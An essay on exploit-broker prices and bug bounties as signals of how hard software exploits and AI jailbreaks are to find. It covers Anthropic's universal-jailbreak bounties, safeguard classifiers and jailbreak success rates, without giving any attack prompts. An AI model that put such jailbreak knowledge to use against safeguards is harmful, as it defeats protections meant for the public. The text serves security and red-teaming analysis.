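# Exploit prices and bug bounty payouts as measures of how hard jailbreaks are to find

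## Exploits, jailbreaks and the people who pay for them

An exploit is a working method of using a flaw in software to do something that the software's owner did not allow, such as reading a stranger's messages. A jailbreak, the nearest equivalent for an AI model, is a way of getting the model to answer questions that its developer trained it to refuse. People have bought and sold exploits since around 2000, and since 2024 AI developers have offered cash to outsiders who find a particularly serious kind of jailbreak.

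The sums matter partly because they seem to measure how hard a product is to break. Companies that sell phones or run chatbots would like to know this, but nobody can observe it directly. A successful attack proves only that someone could find it, and a system with no known successful attack may be strong or may have attracted little effort. So people infer the difficulty from what a working attack sells for and how long it took to find. If a buyer offers millions of dollars for a way into an iPhone, that may mean iPhones are hard to get into, depending on who is paying and what exactly they get for the money.

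### Flaws, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and described how exploits are developed. A researcher finds a flaw and then writes a proof of concept, which shows that the attack succeeds in one case or on one version of the product. Some researchers stop there, while others go on to write a fully functional exploit, which has to work on every version and configuration that a customer's targets might be running.

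Ellis (2026), who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that much of the confusion about the exploit market comes from treating different goods as one. Ellis separates the flaw, the exploit for it, the chain (several exploits joined to take over a well-defended device) and the access that the chain gives to somebody's data. Each has its own buyers and price.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for such a flaw. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to deal with it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, reserves "zero-day attack" for attacks on previously unknown flaws. Google's definition includes any flaw that attackers used before a public patch existed, even if the maker already knew of it, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor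 activity grows*. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) used Google's definition in *Look What You Made Us Patch* and counted 90 zero-days in use during 2025. The count leaves out exploits that their owners have never used, or have used without anyone noticing.

### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak gets a model to answer anyway, which doesn't require any software to malfunction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a borderline case. One tester's report looked like a complete success until the team traced it to an error in how they had deployed their safeguard. The tester had found an ordinary software flaw while looking for a jailbreak.

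Most jailbreaks are narrow, meaning they depend on the wording of one question. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that gets a model to answer most or all of a set of forbidden questions. Developers worry far more about the universal kind. Suppose, as a harmless example, that a model refuses every question about watch repair, and a person who has never opened a watch wants to rebuild one. The job may involve forty questions. If each question needs its own trick, and each trick takes an hour to find, the person needs forty hours. A universal technique that takes ten hours to find works on all forty questions, and a friend can then learn it with almost no effort. The beginner also cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a technique that works only now and then may do more harm than good.

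Sharma and colleagues give the same reasons when discussing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A non-expert would need answers that are reliable, cover the great majority of the steps and give specific detail. The researchers therefore define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that gets answers meeting all three conditions within a domain.

Each programme applies that definition with its own test. For the bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, a technique had to draw detailed answers to all ten questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, also counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that draw answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. An attack that succeeds on three quarters of the questions would pass the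 later test but fail the earlier one. Reports that "nobody found a universal jailbreak" therefore need to include the test used.

The clause about detail is there because a jailbreak can succeed and still produce a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss of quality with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of them correctly under normal conditions, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Buyers of software exploits also worry about reliability, but they face no close counterpart to a jailbreak that works but makes the model's answers worse.

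### Who buys, and what they want

Three kinds of buyer pay for attacks. Ablon and Bogart distinguish them by who receives the flaw first, whether it stays secret and how the buyer intends to use it.

Developers buy flaws in their own products so that they can fix them. They offer rewards, called bug bounties, to outsiders who report flaws, and companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run these programs for them. The developer only needs enough evidence to reproduce the flaw, so bounty researchers generally stop at a basic proof of concept. Some security firms also buy flaws so that they can warn their paying subscribers, and they usually pass the details on to the developer, often with a target of 90 days. In either case, the flaw loses most of its value to attackers once the fix is released.

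AI developers are buyers of this kind, but they want to measure their safeguards as well as fix them. The stated objectives of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) include continuously assessing how well the company's safeguards work and testing whether its monitoring detects attacks. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so most of what outsiders learn about the results comes from Anthropic itself.

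An intelligence service that buys an exploit wants to keep using it, so it doesn't want the product's maker to find out about the flaw and repair it. Some governments buy through an exploit broker, a firm that buys exploits from researchers and resells them. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* describes one broker, Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates, which buys zero-days and sells them to a group of institutional clients. Buyers in this market generally demand exclusivity. Ablon and Bogart found that when a seller leased an exploit instead of selling it outright, a typical contract ran for about two years.

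The customer is thus paying in large part for how long the flaw stays secret. In the RAND collection, which covers 2002 to 2016, exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the flaw was discovered. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart could find no characteristic of a flaw that indicated whether its exploit would last a short or a long time. Ellis thinks 6.9 years is almost certainly too long for 2026, since AI tools now help other people find the same flaws sooner. A buyer who agrees with him should pay less for an exploit, even if it was just as hard to develop.

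Exploit developers can also sell to governments without a broker. Those whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed preferred to deal with customers directly, and one team had had its exploits resold to several parties without its knowledge. A former broker told them there was "no money or future" in the business, but that forecast now looks too gloomy, since Crowdfense advertised a $30 million budget in 2024. Governments also buy finished spyware from commercial surveillance firms, which spread the cost of one exploit chain over many state customers. According to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*, Google could attribute 42 of the zero-days it tracked in 2025, and firmly attributed the first use of 15 to surveillance firms and 12 to states.

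Criminals mostly want exploits they can use quickly, and they care less about secrecy. In Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*, Ablon says that only a very small portion of the black market deals in zero-days, which have little value for ordinary cybercrime. A known flaw is enough, because many owners are slow to install the patch. *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, a study of underground forums over two years by the security company Trend Micro, found an active trade in exploits for both unpatched and patched flaws, with demand depending on an exploit's age. A stolen password may work just as well. Ellis cites figures from the security firm Mandiant showing that 33% of break-ins began with exploits and 16% with stolen credentials. A ransomware gang will therefore not pay much more for an exploit than for the password,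 however many months the exploit took to write.

The same flaw can therefore be worth very different amounts to the product's maker, an intelligence service and a gang, even though it was equally hard to find. There is less evidence for universal jailbreaks, because the published offers come from the models' own developers.

### Safeguard classifiers

Most jailbreak bounties test a safeguard classifier at least as much as they test the chatbot. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens the user's prompts and the main model's answers, and blocks the exchange if it looks harmful. To build one, Anthropic's researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in plain language, have a language model generate many examples of each, and train the classifier to tell them apart. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the paper by Sharma and colleagues,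 gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and a second for the answer, which read the text as it appeared and could cut it off partway. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a classifier that judges each answer together with its prompt. To save computing power, a lighter classifier checks all the traffic first and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computation.

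Most of the protection against jailbreaks comes from the classifier. When Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded with classifiers in place. The time needed to break such a system therefore depends mainly on the classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues rely on this when they compare results from safeguards on two different models.

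A bounty's result also depends on how strict the classifier was. A classifier that blocked everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. The prototype in Anthropic's first universal-jailbreak bounty refused too many harmless questions for the company to deploy it, whereas the system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. Hours of failed attacks on an overcautious prototype are therefore weak evidence about the product that customers eventually use.

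### What the trade leaves on record

Four sorts of record come out of all this buying and testing, and people have used each of them as a sign of difficulty.

Advertised prices are the easiest to find. Crowdfense's public price list for 2024 offered up to $9 million for an attack that takes over a phone by text message without the owner tapping anything. An advertised price is what the buyer says it would pay for the best version of an attack, and a buyer can advertise one for years without buying anything. Ellis treats broker price lists as an upper limit on what sellers receive.

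Payouts, the sums that changed hands, are better evidence, though they can mislead. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight of its questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four participants got through all eight. Anthropic paid out $55,000, $25,000 more than it had promised, because it decided afterwards to reward the two who had not qualified for either prize. The extra money was given in appreciation of their effort, and no participant could have counted on it when deciding whether to take part.

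Hours spent are a more direct measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, but they can mean either the time the successful attacker needed or the time everybody spent, including those who failed. In the February test, that total was roughly 3,700 hours among 339 people. The hours are usually estimates. For the earlier bounty, Sharma and colleagues used usage logs, calibrated against what participants reported, to estimate a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

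The last sort of record is a reward that nobody claimed. In that earlier bounty, 183 active participants attacked the prototype over two months for a prize of up to $15,000, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. This result is some evidence about the cost to break, meaning the expected money or hours a given kind of attacker needs to find one working attack. But it doesn't show how high that cost is, because the prize would have gone unclaimed whether the system would have failed after another few hundred hours or held out for a hundred thousand.

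## The cost to break a system and what a price can say about it

People first proposed using rewards to measure how hard a system is to break because software buyers had no good way to measure security themselves. Anderson and Moore explain the problem in *The Economics of Information Security* with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers similarly cannot check a claim that a product is secure, so they won't pay extra for security, and developers have little reason to spend money on it.

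### Schechter's proposal

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed giving buyers a number for how secure a system is. It defined the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. "Expected" means averaged over good and bad luck, and "lowest" means the cost for whoever can do it most cheaply. The expected cost for a particular kind of attacker, such as a student working alone, will usually be higher.

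Cryptographers judge a cipher by estimating what an attacker would spend to break it with the cheapest suitable machines and the best known methods. Schechter reasons that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants to make a profit. This assumes that the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts, but with mass-market software he often can. Schechter and Smith's *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* therefore compares the cost of one flaw with everything a thief could take from all the organisations that run the same product.

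Nobody can calculate the cost to break ordinary software in this way, because nobody knows where the remaining flaws are. Schechter proposed offering a reward instead and seeing whether anyone claimed it. RSA, the encryption company, had already offered up to $200,000 for breaking its keys.

A firm could use rewards to test both its own product and a rival's. To test the rival's, it offers to buy one working attack. If a tester accepts $100, a criminal could have bought the same attack for $100, so the rival's cost to break is at most $100. To test its own product, the firm promises $250 for every new flaw, fixes each one, and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. Anyone who expected to find another flaw for less than $250 would have looked for it, so the cost to break must now be at least $250. The firm can then advertise that its product is more secure than the rival's, at least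 until the rival fixes the flaw.

The fixed reward is expensive because the firm pays $250 even for flaws that someone could have found for $20. Schechter proposed starting the reward low and raising it over time. The tester who can find a flaw at the lowest cost would like to wait for a higher reward, but has to act before the reward exceeds the next tester's cost, because that tester would then step in. In *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002), Schechter treats the resulting price as the measure of the product's quality.

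### Ozment's auction

Ozment (2004) observed in *Bug Auctions* that a reward that rises until someone claims it is a Dutch auction with the buyer and seller roles reversed. In a Dutch auction, the seller lowers the price from a high start until a buyer accepts. Here the developer is the only buyer and raises the price until a seller accepts.

Ozment's worked example starts the reward at $100 and resets it to that level after every report. The reward grows by a dollar an hour in his sums, though he describes the increase as a dollar a day. A minor defect pays a tenth of the full reward, so a tester who reports one after ten hours earns $11. After two months, the testers go fourteen days without finding anything, and the reward reaches $436. The developer releases the product and sets a new minimum of $250 for security flaws. Customers use it in new settings, and testers report four more flaws.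 No one then reports a flaw for 32 days, so the reward reaches $1,018, and the developer sends that figure to the trade press.

Treating the scheme as an auction raises the question of who will take part. In most auctions a bidder already has some idea of what the goods are worth to him, but a tester has to search before he has anything to sell, and he bears the cost of searching even if he finds nothing. Ozment calls this an entry cost, and it is high. He therefore suggests a large initial reward, public credit for finders, and a guaranteed minimum running time, so that testers can spread the cost of learning the product over several finds.

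Testers might also collude by agreeing to hold back their reports until the price rises. To prevent this, Ozment suggests keeping the exact number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure there are no others. This makes the result harder to interpret, because an unclaimed reward is much stronger evidence that a system is hard to break if 500 people tried than if three did. Even the developer may not know the number, so Ozment suggests a small discount on fees for testers who register in advance.

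Ozment also sets out the drawbacks for the developer, starting with expense. If the number of flaws is known, the total cost is easy to forecast. It is at most the minimum reward times the number of flaws, plus the hourly increase times the hours the auction lasts. With 40 flaws, a $250 minimum and an increase of a dollar an hour for a year, the most the developer would pay is $18,760. But the number of flaws is uncertain, and reports often come in a rush after release, when customers use the product in ways that the testers did not anticipate. The developer also pays for reports that it used to receive free, and every repair may look like evidence of poor work. In Ozment's example, a competitor that runs no such market boasts that nobody has found a flaw in its product.

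### The searcher's calculation

A simple model makes the link between reward and difficulty exact. Suppose that a searcher's time costs *w* dollars an hour, including whatever the searcher could have earned elsewhere. Suppose also that the searcher finds working attacks at a constant rate of *r* per hour, so that an hour's work is as likely to succeed at the end of a long search as at the beginning. The average search takes 1/*r* hours, and so

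expected cost = *w* / *r*.

If the reward is *R*, each hour of searching brings an expected *R* × *r* dollars and costs *w*. The searcher keeps going only if

*R* × *r* ≥ *w*.

The participation condition requires that *R* be at least *w*/*r*, so the smallest reward that will make a person search equals that person's expected cost. Schechter's proposal depends on this equality.

A searcher whose time costs $75 an hour and who finds one attack per 200 hours on average has an expected cost of $15,000 per attack. A $20,000 reward pays an average of $100 per hour of searching, so the searcher continues, but at $10,000 the average falls to $50 and the searcher does something else.

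Other people have different costs. A specialist who charges $150 an hour and needs 50 hours has an expected cost of $7,500, while a novice who charges $20 an hour and needs 1,500 hours has an expected cost of $30,000. If these are the only three people in the world, the cost to break in Schechter's sense is $7,500, even though the specialist charges the most per hour. A $10,000 reward will attract only the specialist.

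Entry costs reduce the number of people who will search. Suppose the $75-an-hour searcher must first spend 20 hours learning the product, which costs $1,500. With a $20,000 reward and no rivals, the search brings an expected profit of $5,000, so the learning is worthwhile. If ten equally good people compete for one prize, the race lasts only 20 hours on average and each can expect a profit of $500 from the search, which does not cover the learning. At most three people could compete and still expect to recover that cost.

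### Claimed and unclaimed rewards

In the model, if somebody searches for a break and claims a $20,000 reward, at least one person's expected cost was $20,000 or less, because nobody with a higher cost would have started. If the reward stays open indefinitely and nobody claims it, everybody's expected cost was above $20,000, because otherwise somebody would have searched and eventually succeeded.

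A bound on the cost is much harder to establish from an unclaimed reward than from a claimed one, because it depends on everyone who might have searched rather than on one person who succeeded. Neither result shows how far the true cost is from the bound, since someone can collect $20,000 as easily for a flaw that took an afternoon to find as for one that took 200 hours.

The upper bound also has exceptions. Ozment points out that an ordinary user may find a flaw by chance, so some sellers have no search costs. Other people search for prestige or pleasure. A tester who values the reputation at $15,000 will spend up to $25,000 worth of time on a $10,000 reward. A criminal who hired the same skill at its market rate could therefore pay more than the reward. Schechter's argument that the criminal could have bought the attack for the same $10,000 fails here, because the tester might never have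 sold it to a criminal.

The winner's spending is a still weaker guide, because the winner is the person who got lucky. Suppose that 40 people, each finding one attack per 200 hours on average, try for up to 20 hours apiece, and that everyone who succeeds wins a prize and stops. About four will succeed, after roughly ten hours each. At $75 an hour, a typical winner has spent about $750, but the expected cost of finding an attack is $15,000. The correct estimate also counts the hours of the people who failed. The group works about 760 hours in total and finds 3.8 attacks on average, which gives 200 hours per find.

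Even the total effort gives only a rough estimate of the average time needed to find an attack when there has been only one find. If a group finds its first attack after 100 hours of combined effort, the natural estimate is 100 hours, but the 90% interval under the constant-rate model runs from about 33 to about 1,950 hours.

### What must be true of the searchers

The lower bound is more attractive to a developer, who would like to say that nobody can break the product for less than the reward. It depends on the assumptions that capable searchers know of the offer, are allowed to take part, expect to be paid, have no better buyer, and keep searching as long as the expected reward exceeds the cost. If any of these assumptions fails, a reward can go unclaimed even though the system is cheap to break.

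The simplest of these is knowing about the offer. If the specialist in the example above never hears about a $10,000 reward, the other two will rightly ignore it, and an observer would conclude that the cost to break is above $10,000 when it is $7,500. This is a serious problem if skill is rare, because reaching thousands of ordinary testers does not make up for missing the few people who could break the system at the lowest cost.

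People who know of the offer must also be able to work on the product under realistic conditions. Schechter asked that testers have full access to it. Ozment replied that the developer of a commercial program would give testers the finished program but not the source code, and might disable some functions to prevent piracy. If the restricted copy halves the $75 searcher's discovery rate, the expected cost rises from $15,000 to $30,000, while a criminal with the full product still has an expected cost of $15,000. Excluding people by age, nationality or employer has a similar effect, since criminals don't follow these rules.

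Searchers may also doubt that the developer will pay. Ozment lists several ways a developer might cheat, such as claiming that it already knew about the flaw, or having an accomplice report a planted flaw so that a large reward resets. If a searcher sees only an even chance of collecting, a $20,000 reward is worth $10,000 to them, and the searcher with an expected cost of $15,000 won't look. An unclaimed reward then supports a lower bound of at most $10,000 on the cost of finding a flaw. Ozment proposes that an independent third party check the reports and hold the prize money in advance, although it will understand the product less well than the developer.

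A buyer who pays more than the developer also breaks the connection between the reward and the cost of finding an attack, because someone may find the attack and sell it elsewhere. Schechter expected any flaw sold on the black market to reach the developer eventually, since either the buyer or the seller could make extra money by reporting it anonymously. Ozment accepts this for flaws that criminals value at less than the reward, but not for flaws that are worth more on the black market or that the finder prefers to exploit personally. Schechter's argument is weakest when the buyer is an intelligence service, which pays for secrecy and would lose it by reporting the flaw.

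Finders can also report a flaw and then sell it to criminals, who can use it until it is repaired. Ozment thinks that nothing entirely prevents this. Resale also makes the developer's reward unreliable as an upper bound on the cost of finding a flaw, because a searcher who expects $20,000 from the developer and $10,000 from a criminal will accept an expected cost of up to $30,000. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if attacks appear before the repair, but this deters resale only when the withheld part exceeds the resale price.

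The last premise requires people to keep searching as long as it is profitable, which means they must know how likely they are to succeed. In the simple model they do know, and a searcher who starts never gives up, because a failed hour doesn't change the chance of success in the next. Real searchers give up because failure makes them less confident that there is anything to find.

Suppose a searcher thinks it equally likely that no attack exists or that one exists and takes 100 hours to find on average. The reward is $20,000 and the searcher's time is worth $75 an hour. Searching is worthwhile at first, because the expected reward from the first hour is about $100. After about 51 hours without success, the searcher puts the chance that an attack exists at 37.5%. The expected reward from another hour has then fallen to $75, so it is sensible to stop. If the attack does exist, the reward is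 nearly three times the $7,500 it would cost on average to find it, yet there is a 60% chance that this searcher will have missed it.

The reward testers require also depends on their finances and tolerance for risk. Someone who finds one attack per 200 hours on average has a 37% chance of finding nothing in the first 200, and many people cannot afford to do $15,000 worth of work for nothing. They will want a reward well above their expected cost, or will prefer a salary. Ozment assumed that testers are indifferent to risk because he knew of no evidence either way.

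How much an unclaimed reward shows about the difficulty of finding a jailbreak depends on how many capable people searched and for how long. Estimating that difficulty when nobody has found one is a statistical problem.

### Five quantities behind one price

Much of the disagreement about exploit prices comes from using one number for quantities that can change independently. The model's *w*/*r* is the cost of finding an attack, but it matters a good deal whether that means the first attack or the next one.

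The cost of finding the first flaw includes everything the searcher had to learn about the product, and it describes the product as it was then. After the developer fixes that flaw, a customer wants to know the cost of finding the next one, which Schechter's standing reward is meant to bound. That cost may be lower for the same searcher, who already knows the product, or higher because the easiest flaw is gone.

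How much a repair helps depends on how the flaws are distributed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and a searcher finds one every 200 hours on average. Repairing one flaw removes 1% of the chance of a find and raises the expected cost from $15,000 to about $15,150. If instead a single obvious flaw accounts for 90% of the chance, repairing it raises the cost to $150,000. Ozment assumed that some flaws are easier to find than others, in which case a series of repairs makes the product harder to break. He acknowledged that Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, had argued for something closer to the equal case, where finding and repairing flaws does little for security. Anderson and Moore report that Ozment's later study of the FreeBSD operating system found that people are likely to rediscover many flaws. This supports his assumption, since people would seldom find the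 same flaw twice in a large pool of equally obscure ones.

Copying a known attack costs far less than finding a new one. Criminals can also rent attacks, and *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation* (2017), a study of an exploit market, concludes that such services may allow "drastic cuts" in development costs. So a system that is expensive to break can still be cheap to attack once one person has paid to break it and begun to share the attack. A rented attack becomes less effective as owners install the fix, and renters then need someone to pay for finding a new one.

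An exploit's value to a buyer need not be related to any of these costs. Schechter and Smith give a formula for what an exploit is worth to a thief who uses it on one victim after another. It subtracts the expected punishment from the expected loot per theft, then divides the result by the chance that each use exposes the flaw. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of taking $20,000 and a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to $200,000. The thief gains $8,000 per attempt on average. If each use has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, the exploit lasts for ten attempts on average and is worth $80,000. If defenders get better at noticing attacks and the chance of exposure doubles to 20%, the exploit is worth $40,000, although it was just as hard to find.

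According to the blog post *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?*, an intelligence service's alternative to an exploit is bribery, spying and other human operations, which are slow, risky and very expensive. The security researcher Mark Dowd said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that no two vulnerabilities are alike, and their appeal depends on the customer's mission as well as the details of the exploit.

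If a finder would search for an exploit for $15,000 and a buyer would pay up to $80,000, any price in between leaves both better off. Where the price settles depends largely on which side has to compete. In Ozment's auction, many testers compete to sell to one developer, which pushes the price down towards their costs. Competition among buyers pushes it up towards what the exploit is worth to them. *Bug Brokers* (Vaas, 2007) described an attempt to make buyers compete, a Swiss auction site called WabiSabiLabi where researchers could offer zero-days for sale. A high price there would have been evidence that a buyer valued the exploit highly, but only weak evidence that it was hard to find.

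Many sales have involved little competition of either kind. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, Miller (2007) describes trying to sell two exploits himself. He found no public record of prices, no easy way to locate buyers, and no safe way to prove that an exploit worked without giving it away. Available estimates suggested that a fair price for a flaw in Internet Explorer might be anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000. Miller lists a dozen questions for judging a flaw's value, and most concern how many computers it reaches and how reliably it works. He includes the difficulty of finding the flaw because one that is hard to find will probably stay secret for longer.

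## Whether exploit brokers' prices track difficulty

Zerodium, whose founder had run the French exploit seller Vupen, published the first detailed list of a broker's maximum prices in November 2015. *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (Paganini, 2015) reports that it offered up to $50,000 for an attack through the Internet Explorer or Safari browser and up to $80,000 for one through Chrome. Sellers had to supply a previously unreported flaw and could not sell it to anyone else or tell the software's maker. Zerodium's customers, which included governments, paid at least $500,000 a year for subscriptions.

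Brokers list their largest sums for a narrow class of attack. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the computer security team of the EU institutions, explains the terms Zerodium used that year. A "zero-click" attack requires nothing from the phone's owner, and an attack with "persistence" remains in place after the phone restarts. Zerodium offered up to $1.5 million for a zero-click attack through WhatsApp and $1 million for one that was not zero-click.

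A seller who meets every condition still receives less than the final buyer pays. Ellis cites Maor Shwartz, who ran the brokerage Q-recon and said in 2019 that he charged a 15% commission when the buyer was a government and 17% when it was a company. The seller got part of the money after about two weeks of testing and the rest over three to six months. Brokers also have limited budgets. Crowdfense's $30 million for 2024 would buy only four iPhone attacks at its top price of $7 million.

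### What buyers have paid

Records of completed sales are scarce. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) collects about 150 prices and ranks them by strength of evidence, with court records first and broker lists sixth out of eight. Many of the better-documented prices are for complete spyware systems, and only a handful are for single exploits.

Miller sold a Linux exploit to a US government agency for $50,000. The agency had first offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and a different agency had offered $10,000. In 2012 a developer sold an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000, of which a middleman took 15%.

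Several more sales came to light in 2015, when emails from the Italian spyware firm Hacking Team leaked. It had bought three Adobe Flash exploits from one Russian developer for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000, and the developer remained free to sell them to others. It also bought exclusive rights to an Adobe Reader exploit for $80,500, down from an asking price of $100,000, and to a Windows exploit for $95,000, down from $150,000.

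These sums fit the range that people in the trade described to Ablon and Bogart. Governments paid $50,000 to $100,000 for most exploits, as much as $300,000 for some, and rarely $1 million. The same people warned that developers and brokers commonly exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them.

The most recent case is harder to interpret. Peter Williams, a former general manager of the exploit developer Trenchant, stole eight exploits from the company and sold them to a Russian broker, Operation Zero, for $1.3 million in total, or about $162,500 each. Operation Zero had advertised payments of up to $20 million for the best attacks on phones. Ellis takes the gap as an example of the discount between an offer and a sale, but the stolen exploits may not have been attacks of that kind. Williams also had no development costs to recover and could hardly have invited rival bids.

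*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* uses the same case to support a rule of thumb that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum. It gives no source for the rule, and the Williams sale came to less than 1% of the maximum, so applying a standard discount to a list price won't give the sale price.

Other buyers may also pay more than a broker's list prices. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times Zerodium's published prices. Given their warning about exaggeration, that claim may be inflated too, but a firm selling directly to governments could plausibly charge more than a broker pays its suppliers.

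### Phone prices from 2015 to 2026

Most claims about rising exploit prices are based on offers for phone exploits, because these are the largest and most widely reported. Accounts differ on how much Zerodium's first price list offered for an iPhone exploit. Paganini gives a maximum of $150,000, while *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* gives $500,000. The higher figure is more plausible, since Zerodium had offered $1 million for an iPhone attack in a promotion two months earlier. Zerodium raised its standing offer to $1.5 million in September 2016.

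The table's entries for later years come from CERT-EU's memo, from CXOToday's *Zero-day Exploits Get Costlier*, a trade-press article about Crowdfense's 2024 list, and from TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which surveyed the public price lists in early 2026.

| Date of list | Broker | Top iPhone offer | Top Android offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million |
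| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million |

Even without Crowdfense's $9 million offer for an attack by text message, which the table leaves out, the best iPhone offer rose at least tenfold in under nine years. Part of that increase comes from comparing different brokers, since Crowdfense was already offering more than Zerodium in 2019. Crowdfense's own iPhone offer rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 from 2019 to 2024.

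### Harder phones and other causes

CXOToday gives the usual explanation, that Apple, Google and Microsoft have made their products harder to hack. A decade earlier, one researcher could find several zero-days and turn them into a working attack, but that now takes a team. If an attack needs five people for a year instead of one, its labour cost rises fivefold, and a broker who kept to the old price would soon have nothing to buy. Ellis also thinks attacks on iPhones, Google's Pixel phones and the Chrome browser are becoming more expensive to find and maintain.

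However, prices vary a great deal even when the difficulty is the same. According to CXOToday, prices in Russia are about four times as high as Crowdfense's, largely because of the war in Ukraine and the sanctions that followed. Russian buyers want to break into the same phones as everyone else. Of the two agencies that bid for Miller's Linux exploit, one offered eight times as much as the other. Both gaps are larger than the increase in Crowdfense's iPhone offer, so harder phones could account for the whole increase or for very little of it.

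Demand is one alternative explanation. Lawfare says many agencies in the US alone have a legitimate interest in such tools but lack the size or skills to build their own. Their budgets have probably grown. In 2013 the National Security Agency set aside $25.1 million for covert purchases of software flaws, according to a leaked budget document. Crowdfense's 2024 price for a single iPhone attack is more than a quarter of that.

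Exploit prices depend on how governments buy as well as on how much they have to spend. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) argues in *Crash exploit and burn* that US procurement prioritises accuracy, trust and stealth so heavily that it relies too much on expensive zero-days. China's agencies use shorter contracts and many contractors, and they keep using an exploit after the flaw becomes public. An American agency may therefore pay much more than a Chinese one for an exploit that was no harder to develop.

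Buyers also pay for exclusivity. In 2015 Zerodium offered up to $80,000 for exclusive rights to a Flash exploit, about twice the $39,000 that Hacking Team paid that year for one that the developer could sell again. Some of the difference may have paid for extra work, because Zerodium also required the exploit to escape from the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps an intruder away from the rest of the computer.

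Some contracts also cover upkeep, because each software update may stop an exploit from working until someone repairs it. Ellis compares two $7 million attacks, one that needs only occasional adjustments and one that needs $200,000 of work a month, or $7.2 million over three years. He argues that on the best-defended products, upkeep costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months.

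Frequent updates from a phone maker make it more expensive to keep access to its phones. This upkeep is a kind of difficulty, but it isn't part of the cost to break. A flaw that took a week to find may need years of expensive maintenance. Price lists seldom make clear how much of this work the seller must do, so a rising offer could reflect more frequent updates even if the first break cost the same as before.

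The value of an exploit also depends on how many people the buyer can use it against. According to a leaked 2016 price list, NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, charged a customer $500,000 for installation, $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, and $800,000 for a hundred more. At those prices, ten customers who each watch 110 phones would bring in $19.5 million, and twenty would bring in twice as much from the same exploit. NSO therefore has a reason to pay more for an exploit when it has more customers.

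NSO charged the same to target iPhones and Android phones, although Zerodium's 2015 list offered five times as much for an iPhone attack as for an Android one. If customers valued the two equally, the gap in Zerodium's offers probably came from differences in the supply of attacks. This is modest evidence that iPhones were harder to break at that time, though Zerodium may have offered more because customers had more iPhone users to watch.

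An exploit's price can depend more on who uses the software than on how many people use it. Someone in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that governments paid about a hundred times as much for exploits for the Tor Browser, an anonymity tool based on Firefox, as bug bounties paid for Firefox flaws. Others said governments usually pay about ten times as much as bug bounties. The remaining factor of ten is hard to attribute to difficulty, because the two browsers share most of their code. Governments presumably care more about the people who use Tor.

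New brokers may also raise prices, since they must persuade researchers to sell to them instead of their rivals. A published price list helps with this and also advertises the broker to customers. Zerodium's chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, broke with industry custom when he announced his prices, and newspapers have reported the top figures ever since. A broker gets this publicity even if nobody ever delivers the attack, so it can cheaply advertise a very large sum for something that rarely comes up for sale.

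### The 2019 reversal

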